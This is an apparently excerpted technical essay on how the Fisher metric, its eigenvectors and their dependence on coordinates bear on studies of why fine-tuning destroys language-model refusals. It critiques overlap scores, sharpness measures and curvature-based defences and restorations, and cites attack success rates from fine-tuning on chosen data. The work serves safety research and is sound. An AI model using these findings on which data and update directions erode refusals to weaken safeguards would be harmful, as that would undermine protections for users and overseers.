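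The axes of the residual stream have no such support. Once the gains are 1, the model works equally well with any rotation of them. The axes inside a head's value vector are even more arbitrary, since any invertible map will do. A single weight in the gate matrix connects a well-defined hidden unit to an arbitrary residual coordinate, so the weight is only partly well defined. Training with Adam may still give the residual axes some meaning, because Adam treats each coordinate separately, but this would depend on the model's training history and would have to be tested.

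A natural unit also isn't necessarily a good place to protect safety. Wei and colleagues deleted the attention heads whose activations best distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and this isolated safety less well than deleting single weights. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, a defence that freezes safety-critical neurons, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After math training, attacks succeeded 27.18% of the time with SN-Tune and 20.78% with nothing frozen.

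## What does the Fisher metric make independent of coordinates?

The Fisher metric measures weight changes by their effect on the model's output probabilities, which are the same in every equivalent version of the model. Lengths and angles under this metric therefore do not change when the coordinates change or when the same symmetry is applied to all checkpoints. But many safety studies use the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, which do depend on the coordinates.

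### From probabilities to a metric

Suppose a model gives answer y to a prompt with probability p(y), and a small change d to its weights turns this into q(y). The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. To see how it depends on d, let g be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Then

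log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

KL(p‖q) ≈ −E[g]ᵀd − ½dᵀE[H]d

where E averages over answers drawn from the model itself. The first term is zero. Since g = ∇p(y)/p(y), the average E[g] equals the sum of ∇p(y) over all answers, and probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum can't change. Differentiating E[g] = 0 once more gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. What remains is

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½dᵀFd, with F = E[ggᵀ]

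F is the Fisher matrix, averaged over a chosen set of prompts. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way for a method that makes language models withhold selected knowledge. Springer and colleagues use it to estimate how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning.

### Why the inner product keeps its value

The Fisher inner product of two updates u and v is

uᵀFv = E[(gᵀu)(gᵀv)]

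Each factor is the first-order change in the log-probability of an answer. In new coordinates with Jacobian J, the update u becomes Ju and the chain rule turns g into J⁻ᵀg, so the factor is unchanged, since (J⁻ᵀg)ᵀJu = gᵀu. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models* (2022) states in a pair of theorems that the matrix changes with the coordinates but the lengths it assigns do not.

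The same argument covers symmetries. If M is a linear symmetry, the models at θ and Mθ give every answer the same probability. Differentiating that equality shows that the gradient at Mθ is M⁻ᵀg. When M acts on all the checkpoints, it also multiplies a and h, so M again cancels from each factor. This works without knowing M, because computing gradients at the new checkpoint gives the right Fisher matrix.

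Kristiadi and colleagues point out that invariance alone is a poor reason to choose the Fisher metric, because other matrices built from the derivatives of a model's outputs transform just as automatically. A better reason here is that ½dᵀFd estimates how much the model's behaviour changes.

The two-weight model needs output probabilities before it has a Fisher matrix. Suppose its answer to an input x is uwx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that x² averages 1. The gradient of the log-probability is then the noise times x times (w, u), so

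F = (w, u)ᵀ(w, u)

with (w, u) written as a row. At the base checkpoint (1, 1), every entry of F is 1. The safety update a = (0.2, 0.1) changes the output by 0.3 to first order and the harmful update h = (0.1, −0.2) changes it by −0.1. Their Fisher inner product is 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03, and their Fisher cosine is

−0.03 / √(0.09 × 0.01) = −1

The two updates looked orthogonal in the original weights, but under the Fisher metric they point in opposite directions, as they did on the quotient space. Doubling u and halving w in every checkpoint changes the row (w, u) to (0.5, 2) and the updates to (0.4, 0.05) and (0.2, −0.1), but their effects are still 0.3 and −0.1.

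This model has only one number to change, so any two updates that affect it must have a Fisher cosine of 1 or −1. The −1 is therefore less impressive than it looks. A language model has many possible answers to many prompts, so its Fisher cosines can fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

Invariance also requires the base and aligned checkpoints to be in the same gauge. Rescaling only the aligned checkpoint changes a to (1.4, −0.45) and raises its first-order effect at the base model from 0.3 to 0.95. The estimated KL divergence rises from 0.045 to 0.45, while the true divergence stays at 0.051.

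### Eigenvectors still depend on the coordinates

An eigenvector of F is a direction v with Fv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Springer and colleagues define the weights' "alignment sensitivity subspace" as the span of the leading eigenvectors, and use a Euclidean projection to measure movement within it. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) also builds its safety-critical subspace from leading eigenvectors. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) interprets each eigenvalue as the sharpness of safety in that direction.

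The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F are not invariant in general, because the two sides of Fv = λv transform differently. When a symmetry M maps an update v to Mv, the left side becomes M⁻ᵀFv and the right side becomes λMv. These still match if M is a rotation, but generally not if M rescales or stretches the weights.

In the two-weight model, the largest eigenvalue is u² + w²:

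| Change to all checkpoints | Euclidean cosine of a and h | Fisher inner product | Largest eigenvalue | Squared length of h along its eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.03 | 2 | 0.0050 |
| u doubled, w halved | 0.83 | −0.03 | 4.25 | 0.0024 |
| u halved, w doubled | −0.83 | −0.03 | 4.25 | 0.0024 |

The last two columns always multiply to 0.01, which is hᵀFh. Only this product is independent of the gauge, so a model can seem to have sharper safety and a fine-tuning run that mostly avoids the sharp direction, or the opposite, without any difference in behaviour.

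Rescaling can also change which sensitive direction has the largest eigenvalue. Suppose F is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the leading eigenvector points along the first weight. If we record that weight in a unit one third the size, its entry becomes 4/9, and the leading eigenvector points along the second weight instead. A defence that protects only the leading direction would then protect a different weight.

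The rank of F survives reparametrization, as does the set of directions d with Fd = 0. But a steep drop in the eigenvalues, which researchers often take as evidence that safety occupies few dimensions, depends partly on the coordinates. Any Fisher matrix of full rank becomes the identity in the coordinates ψ = F^½θ, where all its eigenvalues are 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues replace a curvature matrix H with G⁻¹H, where G is the metric that the original calculation left out. The eigenvalues then stay the same under a change of coordinates, provided both matrices are transformed. For example, the loss θ₁² + θ₂² has H = 2I. Tripling the coordinates reduces the eigenvalues of H to 2/9, but it also changes G from I to I/9, so the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are still 2. Replacing F with G⁻¹F likewise gives eigenvalues that don't depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't determine which G to use.

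### Comparing two Fisher matrices

One can avoid that choice by comparing two matrices that transform in the same way. Let F_s be the Fisher matrix for safety prompts and F_u the one for ordinary, useful prompts. Their generalized eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which

F_s v = λF_u v

has a nonzero solution v. Under a symmetry or a change of coordinates, both sides gain the same factor M⁻ᵀ or J⁻ᵀ, so λ is unchanged and v transforms like any other update. *Operational quantum estimation theory for neutrino oscillations* (2026) uses the same invariance in physics, to compare measurements whose parameters have different units.

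Multiplying the equation by vᵀ shows what λ means:

λ = vᵀF_s v / vᵀF_u v

The KL divergence that a small step causes on safety prompts, divided by the KL divergence it causes on ordinary prompts, does not depend on the coordinates. For example, suppose the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries 4 and 1 on safety prompts (F_s) and 8 and 0.5 on ordinary prompts (F_u). The first weight has the larger effect on safety, but its ratio is only 0.5 because it affects ordinary answers even more. The second weight has a ratio of 2, so it is more specific to safety. Recording the first weight in a smaller unit divides 4 and 8 by the same number, so neither ratio changes.

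*CBD* applies this idea to unlearning. Xie and colleagues compare a Fisher matrix for material to forget with one for material to retain, and train a small auxiliary model along the directions with the highest ratios. This model helps identify prompts that the main model shouldn't answer. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) solves a similar equation, but uses the covariances of each layer's inputs instead of Fisher matrices. Its λ is the ratio of usefulness on a new task to the risk of forgetting old ones.

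#### What damping brings back

F_u usually has directions of zero length, which make the ratio infinite or undefined. Xie and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity and solve

F_s v = λ(F_u + μI)v

With the forget and retain matrices as F_s and F_u, damping adds μI to F_u, which brings back the Euclidean metric. To keep λ invariant, the damping term must transform like a Fisher matrix, from μI to μM⁻ᵀM⁻¹. In the example, μ = 0.5 gives the first weight a ratio of 4/8.5 = 0.47. After tripling that weight's coordinate, the ratio stays at 0.47 if the damping term is transformed, but falls to 0.32 if 0.5I is used again.

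The physics paper avoids damping by dropping directions in which the reference matrix is zero. This loses nothing there, because a direction with no information in the reference matrix can't have any in the other matrix. In the safety case, it would discard directions that change refusals and nothing else, which are the ones a defender hopes to find. Dividing by F_s + F_u instead would keep them. The ratio would then range from 0 to 1, equal 1 for directions that affect only safety, and be undefined only for directions in which both matrices are zero.

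With real data, though, some damping is hard to avoid. A billion-weight model has far more weights than any study has sample gradients. If the gradients are linearly independent, some updates change the sampled safety answers without changing any of the sampled ordinary ones. Every undamped ratio would then be 0 or 1, even if no directions were specific to safety. Damping prevents this by assuming a penalty for movement in unmeasured directions too, and the metric in the damping term determines the size of that penalty.

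Xie and colleagues also finish with a Euclidean step. They convert the selected directions to orthogonal vectors of length 1, the columns of Q, and project the training gradient with QQᵀ. An invariant replacement would multiply the gradient by VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the generalized eigenvectors scaled so that Vᵀ(F_u + μI)V = I, provided that the damping term μI transforms correctly. The difference matters because they work with the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices, whose gauge is arbitrary.

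### Zero lengths, chosen prompts and small steps

The Fisher metric gives zero length to movement along an orbit, because it doesn't change the probability of any answer. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the direction (1, −1) has length zero. Llama-2-7B has at least 25.9 million independent zero-length directions from its known symmetries. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the same loss of rank in the metric at settings that fit the data exactly. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the metric can be degenerate in redundant coordinates.

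The Fisher matrix F gives zero length to movement along a symmetry orbit. This is useful for comparing safety updates, since such movement doesn't affect safety. But it also means that F has no inverse and, strictly speaking, isn't a metric on weight space. Computing F from too few prompts adds more directions of zero length. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so each position in a text can add at most 31,999 to the rank of F. Even without symmetries, it would take at least about 210,000 positions for the rank of F to match the model's 6.7 billion weights.

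The Fisher angle between two updates also depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and the two updates are (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (1, 0), both updates raise the output by 1, so their Fisher cosine is 1. On (0, 1), the first raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so the cosine is −1. On an equal mixture of the two inputs, the cosine is 0. A claim that harmful and safety updates are orthogonal under the Fisher metric is therefore incomplete unless the prompts are specified.

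The approximation also holds only for small steps. A step of 0.5 along (1, −1) from (1, 1) leads to (1.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.75, although the Fisher length of the step is zero. For differences between whole checkpoints, the inner product also depends on where one evaluates F. For a and h, it is −0.03 at the base checkpoint and −0.044 at the aligned one.

Confident refusals make the problem worse. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999, and a weight change lowers this to 0.5. If one number z sets the probability through a logistic curve, z falls by 6.9. The Fisher matrix for z at the starting point is 0.999 × 0.001, and it shrinks toward zero as refusal becomes more certain. It gives an estimated KL divergence of about 0.024, but the true value is 0.685, almost 30 times as large.

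Springer and colleagues allow for changes in the Fisher matrix F by bounding how far its leading subspace can rotate. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, the subspace rotates by at most 2LD/Λ over a distance D, where Λ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace and the largest one outside. The argument is sound in fixed coordinates, but L, D and Λ all change under rescaling.

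### Cheaper versions of the matrix

A full Fisher matrix for seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, which differ in what they preserve:

| Version | Transformations that leave its inner products unchanged | Does ½dᵀFd still estimate the KL divergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All | Yes |
| Empirical | All | Only if the dataset's answers follow the model's own probabilities |
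| One block per weight matrix | Those that act on each matrix separately | Not in general |
| Diagonal | Rescaling, reordering and sign flips of single weights | Not in general |
| Random projection | None exactly | Only with an added error |

#### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher matrix uses answers from a dataset, while the exact one uses answers drawn from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the two matrices can differ by more than sampling noise. In the two-weight model, if every dataset answer differs from the prediction by r times the input, and the input is always 1 or −1, the empirical matrix is r²F. It is zero when the model fits the data perfectly, even though the outputs remain as sensitive to the weights as before.

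With the empirical Fisher matrix, dᵀFd for a safety dataset is the average squared change in the log-probability of the listed refusals. This is reasonable to measure, but it isn't a KL divergence, and it gives the most weight to refusals to which the model assigns low probability. Kunstner and colleagues note that sampling one answer from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the exact Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation, so there is little reason not to sample.

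The empirical Fisher keeps the invariance of the true Fisher because its gradients obey the same chain rule. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) confirms that optimization with the empirical Fisher is still approximately independent of the parametrization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) nevertheless attributes a change in its sharpness measure under layer rescaling to the empirical Fisher. The measure's use of only the diagonal doesn't explain the change either, because rescaling layers multiplies each gradient entry by a constant, so the diagonal transforms correctly. More likely causes are damping that wasn't transformed along with the weights or a change in the sampled data.

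#### Blocks, diagonals and projections

Treating each weight matrix as a separate block discards the interactions between matrices. Llama's symmetries act on each matrix separately, so inner products computed this way are still the same in every common gauge, but they can be wrong. If u and w are separate blocks in the two-weight model, F at (1, 1) becomes the identity, and the inner product of a and h is 0 under every rescaling. The approximation removes the interaction terms that made the two updates opposites, and it gives the orbit direction (1, −1) a positive length.

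A diagonal matrix discards even the interactions between individual weights, so it also fails when a rotation mixes them. Approximations built for a particular purpose can have even narrower guarantees. For example, the one used to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) is provably invariant only when each layer is multiplied by a constant.

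Random projection shortens a list of n numbers by multiplying it by a k by n matrix R with random entries of ±1/√k. The projected inner product of a gradient g and an update d is correct on average. Fisher lengths use its square, though, and the average of that is approximately

(gᵀd)² + ‖g‖²‖d‖²/k

The second term, the error, is a product of Euclidean lengths, so it changes under rescaling. Springer and colleagues project each weight matrix to k = 4,096 dimensions. At that size, the error exceeds the true term whenever the cosine between the gradient and the update is below 1/64 (about 0.016). Cosines between updates to large matrices are often much smaller than that. The score could therefore mostly reflect the update's length, and studies that use such a score should compare it with the score of a random update of the same length.

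### Will a borrowed update work?

The squared cosine that governs how well a borrowed update works, cos_H², comes from a short calculation in *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic*. Let r be the move that the receiving model's own training would make to reach a minimum of its loss. If the loss is quadratic with curvature H, its excess after a move δ is

½(δ − r)ᵀH(δ − r)

Now replace δ with a multiple λ of a borrowed update b. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best multiple,

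λ = bᵀHr / bᵀHb

and substituting it back shows that the borrowed update achieves this share of the gain from r:

(bᵀHr)² / [(bᵀHb)(rᵀHr)] = cos_H²(b, r)

If the loss is the KL divergence from the fully trained receiver's outputs, its Hessian H at the minimum is the Fisher matrix, and the share is a squared cosine measured in the Fisher metric.

The two-weight model shows why this is more informative than a Euclidean angle. Suppose a defender wants to repair the harmful checkpoint (1.3, 0.9) by adding a multiple of the safety update a. The ideal repair is −h. The Fisher cosine between a and −h is 1, although the two are orthogonal in the original weights and a would look useless in a Euclidean analysis. Adding 0.38a, the amount given by the formula, raises the output from 1.17 to 1.29, close to the aligned model's 1.32, and removes 96% of the excess loss. The other 4% remains because the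 loss isn't exactly quadratic.

The proof assumes that H is positive in every direction, which symmetries rule out for an ordinary loss. The formula still works if b and r both have nonzero length under H, but two different updates can then be equally good if the step between them has zero length under H. The paper also bounds the error for a loss that isn't quadratic and shows that the error grows with the cube of the distance moved. That distance is Euclidean, so the error bound depends on the gauge, unlike the predicted share.

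## What have Fisher-based studies of safety found?

Two studies from 2026 use the Fisher matrix to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a model's refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that the training path bends into the directions that safety depends on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning makes refusals more sensitive to the weights of the last layers. Both studies mix coordinate-dependent and coordinate-independent quantities, and both also have problems unrelated to coordinates.

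### The damage expected from a random update

Springer and colleagues measure safety as the average log-probability a model gives to ideal answers. They assume the aligned model already gives every answer its ideal probability. The safety lost after a weight change d is then the KL divergence between the aligned and changed models on safety prompts. For small changes, this is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix.

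Their baseline is an update of length η in a random direction r. With n weights, no direction is favoured and the squared entries of r add up to 1, so E[rrᵀ] = I/n. The expected damage is therefore

½η² E[rᵀFr] = η² tr(F) / (2n)

An update of the same length in the most sensitive direction causes damage of ½η²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. If F has 1,000 equal nonzero eigenvalues and the rest are zero, a random update to a model with seven billion weights causes one seven-millionth of that damage.

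Real fine-tuning does far more harm than random steps do, so real updates can't be random. This fits the earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that refusals survive large random steps. But the random baseline depends on the gauge, because a "random direction" is drawn uniformly from Euclidean directions. In the two-weight model, tr(F) is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so a random step of the same length does, on average, more than twice as much damage at the second point, even though the two models are equivalent.

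### How a path could bend into danger

To explain the extra harm, Springer and colleagues propose an Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model, ∇g the Hessian of that loss, and P the Euclidean projection onto the leading d eigenvectors of F. The condition has three parts:

- Safety is sensitive to few directions. The first d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
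- Fine-tuning starts out almost orthogonal to those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The path bends towards them, so ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The rest is a calculation about gradient descent with very small steps, which follows dθ/dt = −g. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, −(∇g)(dθ/dt) = (∇g)g. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²(∇g)g + terms of order t³

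Inside the sensitive subspace, the second part of the condition makes the first term tiny. The acceleration term takes over, and the drift has a Fisher length of about ½γt². Damage is half the squared Fisher length:

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. If training moved straight into the sensitive directions from the start, doubling the time would multiply it by four. (The published law has an additional factor of λ, but γ as defined above already includes F, and the proof yields γ²t⁴.)

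Because the initial orthogonality is only approximate, the linear term dominates at first. The t⁴ growth can begin only once t exceeds about 2ε√λ_max/γ.

#### A model that meets the condition and stays safe

The proof has a gap. The estimate ½dᵀFd has an error of order ‖d‖³. Since training moves the weights a distance roughly proportional to t, this error is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The lower bound on the damage can then be negative, in which case it doesn't show that any damage occurs.

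The error can cancel the predicted damage completely. For example, in the two-weight model at (1, 1), with 1 as the ideal output, the fine-tuning loss ½(u² − w²) has gradient (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the one sensitive direction, (1, 1). The Hessian of this loss is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, so the acceleration is (1, 1), which points along the sensitive direction and has a Fisher length of 2. All three parts of the condition hold with γ = 2, and the law predicts damage of ½t⁴. But the training path, u = e⁻ᵗ and w = eᵗ, bends only because it follows the curved orbit uw = 1, so the output stays at exactly 1 and the model loses no safety.

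The law can be repaired by measuring acceleration in the model's log-probabilities instead of its weights. Let c(y) be the second derivative of the log-probability of answer y along the path. If the first derivatives are zero, the damage is approximately

t⁴ E[c(y)²] / 8

This c(y) has two parts, one from the acceleration of the weights and one from the curvature of the log-probability. Springer and colleagues count only the first. In the example, the corresponding parts for the output are 2 and −2, which cancel, so nothing changes. For a given training path, the repaired version also doesn't depend on the coordinates.

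The fine-tuning path still depends on the parametrization, because gradient descent assumes a Euclidean metric. If someone doubles u and halves w before fine-tuning, the same loss has the gradient (0.5, −2) and the sensitive direction becomes (0.5, 2). Their inner product is −3.75, so the two are no longer orthogonal, and training now changes the output from the first step. Equivalent checkpoints do learn differently, so the condition describes a checkpoint together with an optimizer. The theorem doesn't cover Adam or AdamW.

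Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they think would take too much computation, or track how damage grows during training, so the t⁴ law is untested. The idea that initial orthogonality offers little protection is more plausible than the law, because a path that starts out orthogonal can still turn.

### Does the overlap score predict harm?

The experiments test two other parts of the theory. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues computed a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of matrix. Some of that drop would occur whatever the answers were about, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Springer and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary text.

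They then defined an overlap score for the finished update. With δ for the change to a matrix written as one long list, and R for the random projection,

OS = (Rδ)ᵀ F (Rδ)

Without the projection, the score would be the squared Fisher length, which is the same in every common gauge. The projection introduces error, so a high score may just reflect a large update.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5.

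| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
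| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers, and much lower for the summaries, the random instructions and the math problems. It did not identify the instructions chosen to break safety, even though training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this.

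The math problems also fit the pattern poorly, because they raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, nearly as much as the risky financial advice did, yet are in the low-scoring group. For this model, the score seems to track how bad a dataset's content looks more closely than how much harm the dataset does. A useful control would be the plain squared length of each update. If that separated the datasets equally well, the Fisher matrix would not be improving the separation.

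Springer and colleagues hope to use the score to assess risk before deployment. Computing it requires no harmful test prompts, but it can only be done after fine-tuning because it uses the finished update. They describe the loss of safety as unavoidable, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness at 1.10, no higher than before fine-tuning.

#### Why does it fail for LoRA?

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces intruder dimensions that shift the model's leading eigenvectors. They say this supports their theoretical result on "parametrization dependence", but the paper contains no such result. Its appendices prove the main theorems, bound how far the sensitive subspace can rotate, and relax the assumption of ideal probabilities, all in one fixed set of coordinates.

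Intruder dimensions are also an odd explanation. They are singular vectors of the fine-tuned weight matrices, but the score's Fisher matrix comes from the model before fine-tuning, so LoRA can't change it. The arbitrary gauge of LoRA's two thin matrices can't matter either, because the score uses their product. The updates may have been too large for a quadratic approximation, or may have damaged safety through interactions between matrices, which the score ignores. Comparing the score with the actual KL divergence on safety prompts would show whether the approximation had failed.

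### Where does fine-tuning change the curvature?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares safety with an ordinary skill, which the eigenvalue test did not do. It studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including some copies with extra training on refusals. For each weight matrix, the paper computes one Fisher matrix from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and another from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. It calls the largest eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix the sharpness.

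Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. The top five made up 65.7% and 51.6%. Extra training on refusals lowered the safety sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions then raised the sharpness of the last layer's down matrix by a factor of 11.2, while the middle layers became even flatter. The same fine-tuning raised the last layer's science sharpness by a factor of only 1.2 in a model trained on science questions.

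The same 100 instructions greatly weakened refusals. In a Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, attack success rose from 0% to 85.7%. It rose from 0% to 59.6% with 10,000 safety examples, and from 6.2% to 75.4% in the original Instruct model. Accuracy on science questions changed much less, falling from 90.9% to 77.4%.

#### Which of these numbers depend on the gauge?

All the curvature figures are eigenvalues or shares of eigenvalues, so none is strictly invariant, but some are more fragile than others. Dividing a whole down matrix by 10 and multiplying the up matrix by 10 raises every eigenvalue of the down matrix's Fisher block a hundredfold. Comparisons of raw sharpness between two layers, or between Llama and Qwen, are therefore unreliable, because their weights may be on different scales.

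A ratio between two nearby checkpoints is safer, because this kind of rescaling multiplies both eigenvalues by the same number. An uneven rescaling can still change the ratio. Suppose the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 before fine-tuning and 4 and 3 afterwards, so the largest eigenvalue stays at 4. If we record the second weight in a unit three times as large, the entries become 4 and 9 before and 4 and 27 after, and the largest eigenvalue now triples. The contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 is probably too large for a mild rescaling to erase, but nobody seems to have checked.

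#### Gradients shrink when refusals are easy

A bigger worry is that the eigenvalues in *When Safety Routing Breaks* may fall simply because the model gets better at producing a fixed list of refusals. The paper computes the empirical Fisher matrix from gradients for those refusals, which shrink as the refusals become more probable. Suppose a single number z sets the probability p of refusal through a logistic curve. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.0025, which would account for the whole hundredfold drop. The exact Fisher, p(1 − p), would fall only about fivefold. The 100 prompts also came from the same dataset as the extra safety training, so that training should make those refusals especially likely.

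The later rise could have the same cause. If fine-tuning lowers p from 0.95 to 0.83, the empirical Fisher grows more than elevenfold. Fine-tuning did weaken refusals, so gradients should be larger afterwards even if the shape of the landscape had not changed. The location of the change is better evidence of a change in shape than its size is, because a change in p alone would tend to affect all layers in the same direction, whereas the middle layers became flatter and the last one became sharper.

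The first eigenvalue's high share may also reflect the wording of refusals more than safety. For any list of answers with average gradient m, the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix is at least ‖m‖². With the exact Fisher matrix, m is zero. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so their gradients probably share a large common part, whereas answers to science questions vary. One could test this by pairing 100 harmless questions with the same stock phrase and computing the share again.

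Sharpness before fine-tuning also doesn't predict how fragile a model is. Attack success on Llama rose by 59.6 percentage points in the model with 10,000 safety examples and by 69.2 points in the original, a much smaller difference than a hundredfold drop in sharpness should have produced for an update of the same size. The increase in last-layer sharpness can't show whether sharpness predicts fragility either, because the paper measured it after refusals had already failed. Measuring sharpness and refusals every few steps would show which changes first.

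#### Choosing data by gradient angle

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also tests a Euclidean explanation, in which harmless examples break safety because their gradients resemble those of harmful ones. One selection method ranks Alpaca examples by the cosine between these gradients. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples still raised attack success to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random ones. The supposedly safer data chosen by a second method gave 61.8% in that model. In the model with 10,000 safety examples, the second method's data gave 70.6%, compared with 63.4% for random data.

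Gradient angles therefore give some information about the danger, but choosing data by them isn't an adequate defence. The angles also depend on the gauge. In the two-weight model, a rescaling turned orthogonal gradients into conflicting ones.

### Defences that use curvature

*AlignGuard-LoRA* penalizes movement in sensitive directions during fine-tuning. It splits the update into a part ΔW_A along the leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix and a remainder, then adds the penalty

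λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖²

The method also adds terms that stabilize the remainder and keep the two parts from interfering with each other. The paper reports that the method reduces the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, without reducing task performance. The paper's test, DriftCheck, has 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts.

This method computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, not from safety data, so the leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the task is most sensitive. *AlignGuard-LoRA* justifies this choice with a separate test in which small components along these directions reduced refusals a lot. That result would make sense if sensitive directions matter for everything the model does, as Ponkshe and colleagues found for the leading alignment directions, so it is weak evidence that these directions are specific to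 alignment.

Splitting the update also makes an otherwise invariant penalty depend on the parametrization, because the split relies on leading eigenvectors. In the paper's example, the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries 9 and 1, so the first weight is the one to protect. Measuring that weight in a unit one third the size makes both entries 1, which leaves no basis for protecting one weight more than the other.

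#### Repairing a model afterwards

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start from a model that has already lost some of its refusals. They want to make harmful text less likely without disturbing the new task. If g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on ordinary ones, the most efficient small step is in the direction

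H⁻¹g

For example, if g = (1, 1) and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the step H⁻¹g is along (0.1, 1), which mostly avoids the weight that ordinary text depends on. Plain gradient ascent would step along (1, 1). An exact H⁻¹g step makes the same change to the model in any linear coordinates, so it avoids the problem with eigenvectors.

On AdvBench, this method lowered the share of harmful responses from a LoRA-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for *Safe LoRA*. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 24.7% to 1.5%. On Llama-2-7B, both methods reached 0%. The reduction was proportionally smaller after full fine-tuning, where the share fell from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama-2-7B.

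The comparison with *Safe LoRA* can't isolate the effect of curvature because the methods differ in several ways. For example, *Safe LoRA* uses no harmful examples, while Bach and colleagues use 50 to compute g and another 256 to estimate the curvature.

Their comparison with gradient ascent is much closer to a direct test of the metric, because ascent is the same step with H replaced by the identity matrix. With the same data and similar limits on update size, gradient ascent left harmful responses at 24.5% and lowered the score on a science reasoning test from 51.8 to 30.5. The curvature-aware method left harmful responses at 3.0% and raised the score to 53.3. If the metric were the only difference, this would be strong evidence for using curvature.

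Another difference is that Bach and colleagues shrink the LoRA weights towards zero at every iteration, which by itself moves the model back towards the safe one it came from. The formula they give for gradient ascent has no such term. On Qwen, the correlation between the repaired and original models' losses on ordinary text rose from 0.014 to 0.456 over three iterations, as expected if the repair partly undid the fine-tuning. The model kept most of what it had learned, so shrinkage may not explain everything. Applying only the shrinkage until the task loss matched the repaired model's would show how much it explains.

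Their curvature estimate is also very rough. It uses L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates H⁻¹ from pairs of weight changes and gradient changes. With ten pairs, the approximation can differ from the identity matrix in at most 20 directions, while LoRA at their settings trains about 13.6 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. In every other direction, the step is an ordinary Euclidean step. The 20 directions may still be important, since the method builds them from gradients. But it scales each weight change and each gradient change to length 1, which discards most of the information about the strength of the curvature.

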